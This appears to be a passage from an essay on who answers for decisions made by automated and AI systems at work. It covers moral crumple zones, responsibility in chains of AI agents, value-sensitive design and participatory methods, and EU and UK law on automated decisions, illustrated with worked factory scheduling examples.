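*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how, when responsibility for an accident is unclear, blame can fall on the person closest to an automated system, even if that person had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight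 447.

In a more recent example, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 while driving itself. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators also found that the software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and criticised how Uber supervised its drivers. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Someone who is at fault, as this driver was, can still be a moral crumple zone if their share of the blame is much larger than their share of the control.

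The night operator at the dressing plant could easily end up in this position. Suppose the temperature was one of 40 readings on a screen, and the operator clicked "acknowledge" when it changed. Investigators would find the operator's name and the time of the click in the log, but they would have to look much further to learn that nobody had told the operator what temperature the new film needed.

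In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management who regularly used AI systems at work, and found less dramatic cases of the same mismatch. The doctors still made the final decisions they answered for, but the bank staff had to explain loan decisions that software had made. One banker described being "the person sitting in front of the customer", and so the one the customer asks about a refusal.

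The bankers often could not explain the software's decisions. One recalled two friends in very similar situations, one of whom got a loan while the other did not, and could only apologise. Others thought the software misjudged customers who had gone bankrupt because of medical bills or a natural disaster, but they had few ways to add that context or change the decision. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, because the workers answer for decisions they no longer have the power to make.

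The asymmetry can also arise when workers are formally free to disagree. A recruiting director said that the AI's recommendation had become the starting point, and that people had to justify themselves to the team only if they rejected it. At a restaurant or shop chain with automated scheduling, a crew member wanted to know why the same colleague always got the same station. Explaining one day's assignment would not have answered the question, because it was about a pattern over many shifts.

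Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these problems are. Each kind of system also came from a different sector, so the study cannot separate the effect of the AI's role from the effect of working in a bank or a hospital. A larger field study reached a similar conclusion. According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić spent several years studying banking, recruitment and biotechnology, and found that employers expect workers to defend decisions made by AI.

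Common advice on governing AI could make this worse. SmarterArticles reports that MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked 29 experts whether governance that treats AI agents as autonomous decision-makers will fail, and 72 percent agreed. The resulting article recommends naming a human who is accountable for every decision and governing the whole system, including its developers and the company that uses it. Naming someone is much easier, so a company may do only that. The named person is a safeguard if they can pause the system, change its settings and obtain an explanation, but without these powers they have mainly been chosen in advance to take the blame.

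### Responsibility in chains of AI agents

Companies increasingly use AI agents that pass work to other agents. At the packaging plant, one agent might forecast orders, another plan production and a third call in the operators. If each of ten steps has an independent 2 percent chance of error, about 18 percent of runs will contain at least one error, even though every step looks reliable. SmarterArticles describes a paper in the journal *Digital Society* that calls the gradual loss of responsibility across such steps a "responsibility cascade".

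Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, give three reasons why it is hard to hold anyone responsible for these failures. No single person controls every step, agents act faster than people can intervene, and existing laws and norms assume that humans make decisions one after another. One response to the speed of these agents is to have machines supervise other machines, a trend that *Responsibility, Habit, and Control* (2026) describes in transport, healthcare and finance. This may catch more errors, but somebody must also answer for the supervising system's mistakes.

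*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, treats chains of delegation between AI agents like subcontracting. If agent A gives a task to B, and B passes part of it to C, then B must check C's work and answer to A for the whole task. If C makes a mistake, A claims compensation from B, and B claims it from C. To keep responsibility from weakening as chains get longer, the paper proposes "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. Permanent records would show who delegated what to whom.

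The proposal would clarify where a claim should go, but an agent can pay only with money someone has set aside for it. The paper suggests that agents deposit money before starting a task. A deposit could cover a late delivery but is unlikely to cover a crushed hand, so a firebreak's value depends on whether the company or insurer behind it can pay. Because managers may approve frequent requests for new authority by habit, the paper recommends demanding more of their attention only when a task is risky or uncertain.

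*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examined the terms of service of AI agents and found that they make users responsible for the output, however much the agent did by itself. It proposes instead recording separately who started an action, approved the plan, carried it out and put the result into use. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that important gaps in legal liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models.

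*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) tries to calculate each party's share of responsibility from records of what the agents did. In its example of an agent that navigates websites, the end user's share is negligible unless the user had authorised the action or been told of the risk. The terms of service provide almost the reverse. The records can help show what each party contributed to a failure, but contributing to a harm is different from deserving blame for it. Calculating exact shares also requires people to choose weights for different kinds of responsibility.

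Even good records do not help a person who has too much to review. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) considers software teams whose agents write code faster than people can understand it. A reviewer with six hours can spend ten minutes on each of 36 changes, but only one minute on each of 360. The reviewer still formally approves all of them. Automated checks can widen the gap between what reviewers approve and what they understand, because reviewers come to rely on the checks. The paper recommends making people responsible for whole batches or systems instead of individual decisions.

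The packaging plant could do this by making one manager responsible for each month's rosters. The manager would see how many extra nights each operator worked, examine 20 call-outs in detail and have the power to switch the scheduler off. They would probably notice if the same two operators had worked every extra night, which a supervisor approving one message at a time could miss. But a monthly review comes too late for an operator who has just had surgery and gets a message at four o'clock. That operator needs to be able to call someone who can change that night's roster.

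## Design methods and laws that widen what is considered

A telephone number helps the operator who has just had surgery, but only with that night's roster. Organisations can also look for what a system will leave out before they install it, and some laws require them to consider certain things.

### From affected people to testable requirements

Value-sensitive design is a method that Batya Friedman, a researcher in information science, and colleagues have developed since the 1990s. Designers move back and forth between three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, they list the people a system affects and the values at stake. In the empirical investigation, they observe those people and ask what matters to them. In the technical investigation, they examine how the system's features help or harm those values.

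At the moulding plant that had to choose between plans A, B and C, the planners are direct stakeholders because they use the scheduler. The crew and the hospital's patients are indirect stakeholders because they are affected by its results without using it. The plant's objective originally left out the patients because the hospital's contract has no penalty for lateness. Listing the people affected would have revealed this omission, whereas reviewing the contracts would not. Someone could then call the hospital and learn, for example, that it can borrow tubing for four hours but not for 12. The technical investigation might find that the order form has nowhere to record that a product is for medical use.

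A phrase like "patients' health" is still too general for a programmer to implement. In *Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2013), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel describes a hierarchy with values at the top, norms below them and specific requirements at the bottom. For patients' health, the plant could adopt the norm that late deliveries must not endanger patients, and then require that no medical order be more than four hours late unless the hospital agrees. Someone who accepts the value can still dispute the four-hour limit.

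In 2021, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, an international professional body, published IEEE 7000, a standard for this kind of work that sets out five processes.

| Process | At the moulding plant |
|---|---|
| Explore the context | Describe how planners will use the scheduler and list everyone it affects |
| Elicit and rank values | Ask what good and harm it could do, how it could affect people's character and which duties it could breach, then rank the values that emerge |
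| Define ethical requirements | Write the four-hour limit for medical orders |
| Design for ethical risks | Look for ways the limit could fail, and make sales staff state whether each order is medical |
| Manage transparency | Tell the crew and customers what the limits are and whom to call about them |

The plant can test the requirement by running the scheduler on old orders. Plans A and B fail because they deliver the tubing 12 hours late, and plan C passes. The plant should also test an order that somebody forgot to mark as medical, because the limit does not protect patients who depend on unmarked orders.

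IEEE 7000 makes a company rank its values but does not determine the right ranking, and there may not be one if the values have no common scale. A plant could complete all five processes and still put patients last. In *What Values in Design?* (2011), Noëmi Manders-Huits made a related objection to value-sensitive design, arguing that without an ethical theory it cannot distinguish what people value from what they ought to value. The objection is sound, but it applies equally to a plant that never asks people what they value.

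### European principles on the factory floor

In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission published four principles for trustworthy AI. Guillen and Teodoro (2022) turned them into measures for manufacturing.

| Principle | Measures for a factory |
|---|---|
| Human autonomy | Train operators to assess and challenge the system, and weigh the effects of surveillance before installing it |
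| Prevention of harm | Involve workers in development, prepare a fallback for failures, and monitor accuracy |
| Fairness | Test the data and design for bias, make the system usable for operators of any age or ability, and offer redress |
| Explicability | Document the data and methods, and explain in plain language any output that harms a worker |

Guillen and Teodoro call this a first attempt, and most of the measures lack thresholds. For example, they say accuracy should be "particularly high" where a system can hurt operators, but an engineer would need a number. Their most useful point may be that workers count as vulnerable, because employers have more power and information. An operator may tell a manager that the new sensors are fine out of fear of saying anything else, so a plant that wants honest answers should have someone else ask.

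Tan and Hoffmann (2026), in *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector*, describe what companies have done with such principles. Both work for ABB, which sells automation equipment. Most of the industrial guidelines they discuss date from 2017 to 2019, and companies wrote them partly to win customers' trust and partly to head off regulation. Tan and Hoffmann would rather build ethics into development by designing systems with the people who will use them, adding software that explains a model's output, and training engineers in ethics as well as machine learning.

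They also argue that ethical demands can lead to better products. One of their examples is a robot that learns to tell a person's normal touch from a dangerous collision and slows down when it predicts a collision. Another is the demand that a model save more energy over its life than it takes to train and run. Energy costs money, so a company has its own reason to check this.

In these examples, the ethical choice is also profitable. The cases where ethics and profit conflict are harder. Tan and Hoffmann mention an operator who asks an AI assistant how to run a chemical process in an unsafe state that looks more profitable. A scheduler that calls in the cheapest operator for a fourth night also saves money, so the plant has no efficiency incentive to correct it.

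### Letting people set the weights

In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee, Daniel Kusbit and colleagues had people build the formula themselves rather than only consulting them. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers take surplus food from donors to organisations that feed people. Someone has to decide where each donation goes. A nearby recipient saves the volunteer a long drive, but one further away may serve a poorer area.

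Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance, local poverty and how recently they had received food. A program inferred from each participant's choices how much each feature mattered to that person. Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand. They then chose whichever model represented them better.

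For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients. The system combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives a recipient more points the higher it stands in each ranking. Participants decided how much each group's rankings should count, and gave the most weight to the staff's. The system recommends the recipients with the most points, and a member of staff makes the final choice.

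When tested on past donations, the combined algorithm favoured poorer areas more than the staff had, without making journeys longer. Participants felt that their models represented them, and the exercise exposed inconsistencies in the staff's decisions. It is encouraging that a group could improve on its own habits by writing them down, but a comparison with past donations cannot show how recipients and volunteers would respond over several years.

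The result of a Borda count at the moulding plant depends heavily on which groups are included and how they are weighted. Suppose an operator, a planner and the hospital's buyer each give two points to their favourite plan, one to the next and none to the last. The buyer has no preference between A and B, which are equally late, so the buyer gives each half a point.

| Plan | Operator | Planner | Hospital buyer | Total |
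|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

B wins. If the buyer isn't invited, C comes last with one point, behind B with three and A with two. If the buyer's ranking counts twice, C wins with five points to B's four. The count also ignores how much each person has at stake, so a patient's life and the planner's 400 euros can earn the same two points. The plant would do better to settle the four-hour limit first and vote only on plans that meet it.

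Lee, Nigam, Zhang and colleagues tried similar methods on work schedules in *Participatory Algorithmic Management* (2021), with 25 shift workers and three managers. The workers wanted different things from their own shifts but agreed more on how a manager should divide shifts fairly. A plant could therefore let operators set their own preferences and agree on one common rule for conflicts. The study examined how well the methods captured workers' views, not whether anyone's schedule improved.

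A veto gives workers more power than consultation does. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement on when shifts begin and end, and on technology that monitors workers' conduct or performance. A works council can use this power to demand a limit on consecutive night shifts, which a workshop participant could only suggest.

### Who is missing from the room

The four groups in *WeBuildAI* did not include the people who ate the food. The organisations that served them could speak for them, but an organisation may prefer a large delivery at a convenient hour while its clients would rather have fresh vegetables. At the packaging plant, a workshop at two in the afternoon would miss operators asleep after a night shift. Agency workers may have left before the scheduler arrives, and people the plant will hire next year cannot attend.

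Automating one job can also affect people who do other jobs. Europe's Rail's *D32.4* (2026) reports that automatic train operation increased traffic controllers' workload because its information did not fit the traffic management system they used. A project team that consulted only train drivers would have missed this. The report concludes that successful automation depends heavily on organisational factors, such as involving its users in the design.

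*Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warns that companies can use participation to make a system look legitimate without giving participants any power. A plant can guard against this by publishing what each group asked for and how the plant responded. This would let people who were left out see who had spoken on their behalf, though it would not bring them into the process.

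### Why engineers resist

Trentesaux and Karnouskos (2020) write in *Ethical Behaviour Aspects of Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems* that engineers and industrialists often treat ethics as an add-on. They discuss five reasons for this, including the beliefs that safety studies are enough and that ethics is not the engineer's problem. Trentesaux and Caillaud add that researchers tend to stay with technical questions they know how to handle.

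The belief about safety is partly justified. Safety engineers have established methods, legal backing and often the authority to stop a project, while a specialist in ethics may have none of these. But a safety study is designed to identify risks of injury. A roster that gives the same two operators every extra night could pass because each rest period is legal, and the study would not address a system that reveals operators' individual performance to their colleagues.

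Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the Safety of Autonomous Systems*, argue for discussing social and ethical factors explicitly within the safety framework. This is a practical compromise, since engineers already attend safety reviews and have to answer the questions raised there. But a form designed to record the probability and severity of accidents may have no place for a complaint about fairness, so the plant would have to change the form as well as the review's agenda.

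The belief that ethics is someone else's problem partly reflects how companies are organised. Tan and Hoffmann explain that large companies usually leave AI ethics guidelines to their legal, integrity and sustainability teams. The engineer who decides how much a strain point counts may never meet anyone from those teams. Tan and Hoffmann also say that people in industry mostly see ethics as opposed to business goals, and that many engineers do ethical work without calling it that.

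This last point makes the evidence of neglect harder to interpret. In *The emergence of ethics engineering in industrial cyber-physical systems*, Leitão and Karnouskos (2022) searched for papers on ethics and intelligent systems and found 3,815, of which only 68 concerned industrial systems. Medicine and self-driving cars were the most common subjects. The search could have missed papers on preventing robots from hitting people, because they might not mention ethics. It could also have missed papers on sharing out night shifts for the same reason, but it is less likely that many of those exist.

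Trentesaux and Karnouskos propose that designers should always have to justify including ethics or leaving it out. This would take little effort. An engineer could write "no effect on people" in the file for a pump controller, but would find it much harder to write that for a shift scheduler.

### Whether ethics reviews change decisions

A code of ethics seems to do little by itself. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios. The participants they told to consider the code made much the same choices as the others.

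Reviews may have more effect when a decision, such as funding, depends on them. Before releasing certain AI grants, Stanford University required applicants to explain how they would deal with risks to society. In *Ethics and society review* (2021), Bernstein, Levi and colleagues report that the review covered 41 proposals in its first year, and that 58 percent of the researchers said it had influenced their project's design. People may exaggerate the influence of a process they have just been through, and nobody compared the projects with similar ones that had no review. Review had only a limited effect in Amsterdam, where the Participation Council's objections led the city to remove some variables from its welfare model, Smart Check, but not to reconsider the project.

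Public disclosure requirements can also produce few disclosures. New York City makes employers publish a yearly bias audit if they use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. The law covers only tools that largely replace human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs qualify, so an outsider cannot tell whether the other 373 were breaking the law.

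Companies make the opposite complaint, that reviews involve too much paperwork. Tan and Hoffmann report that industry mostly ignored certification schemes for trustworthy AI because of the administrative work, and they list "ethics-washing", or using ethics for show, as a risk for companies. Both complaints can be true of the same review. A plant could check whether a review changed more than the documentation by running a month of old orders through its scheduler as it was before and after the review, and comparing the plans.

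### European law in December 2026

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the European Union a right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

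The article therefore lets that human consider whatever the person tells them, such as that there is a small child at home. It does not cover decisions that each have only a minor effect. A court might not consider a single night shift a significant effect, although a hundred could ruin someone's health.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organizations to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman, and a bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA said the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it, because otherwise neither SCHUFA nor the bank might have to answer for it under Article 22. By the same reasoning, a ranking that supervisors almost always follow could itself count as an automated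 decision.

Earlier that year, an appeal court in Amsterdam found that Uber's decisions to shut drivers out of its app were automated, because staff had played little more than a symbolic part in them. In 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles behind such a decision, and that a mathematical formula is not enough of an explanation.

Article 22 also restricts fully automated decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. This protects operators from a scheduler that avoids anyone with a medical condition. But it also gives the plant a reason to withhold information about an operator's surgery from the scheduler, even though the scheduler should take the surgery into account. The plant can avoid this problem by sending such cases to a supervisor.

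The European Commission has proposed clarifying that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), national governments agreed their position on changes to the data protection rules on 21 October 2026. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), so the current Article 22 remains in force.

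Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. These overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Employers must give them the necessary training and authority. The act thus makes a company consider whether anyone could correct a mistake, but it does not ensure that overseers will do this well. Employers must also tell workers about a high-risk system before using it, but they do not have to ask workers what it should optimise.

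These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and managing workers, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The machinery rules will instead cover AI in machinery, and the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to them by 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market when the duties start, and later copies of the same model, are exempt until their design changes significantly. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline for complying, in August 2030. Tan and Hoffmann note that industrial software often runs for ten years or more. A scheduler that a plant buys in 2027 could therefore still be exempt in 2037.

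The act may not cover the packaging plant's scheduler. Its list of high-risk uses includes allocating tasks based on individual behaviour or personal characteristics. The car-parts scheduler, which uses workers' preferences and strain, probably qualifies, but a scheduler that considers only certificates and wages might not. As with health data under Article 22, the system that considers more information about people faces stricter rules.

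**The Platform Work Directive.** Around 43 million people in the EU work through apps whose algorithms can hire them, assign their tasks, set their pay and dismiss them (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026). The directive gives them the right to get information about these systems, have a human review significant decisions, and contest decisions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). A human must make any decision to close a worker's account. Platforms may not use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health, and must regularly assess the systems' effects with workers' representatives.

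Of the three European laws, this one comes closest to requiring the considerations that schedulers tend to omit, because it covers the effect of many small decisions on a person's health. But it does not protect the packaging plant's operators or Amazon's warehouse staff, who do not work through a platform. Subcontracting is another difficulty, because a rider in German food delivery may take orders from an app but have a contract with another firm. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, favour banning subcontracted labour in that industry.

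Most platform workers cannot use the new rights yet either. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The four that met it were Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Elsewhere, a worker generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company until the national law exists.

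### The British alternative

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since loosened it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company can generally let a machine make a significant decision alone, without needing one of the EU's three exceptions. The company must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. The stricter rule still applies to decisions that use sensitive data.

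EU and British law both give the affected person a chance to add what the machine missed. Under EU law, the first question is whether a machine should decide alone, while British law mostly leaves that to the company and relies on people to object afterwards. The British approach saves effort when the decision is right or easy to reverse. It works less well for an operator who is afraid to complain, or who learns only after the night shift that there was a decision to contest.
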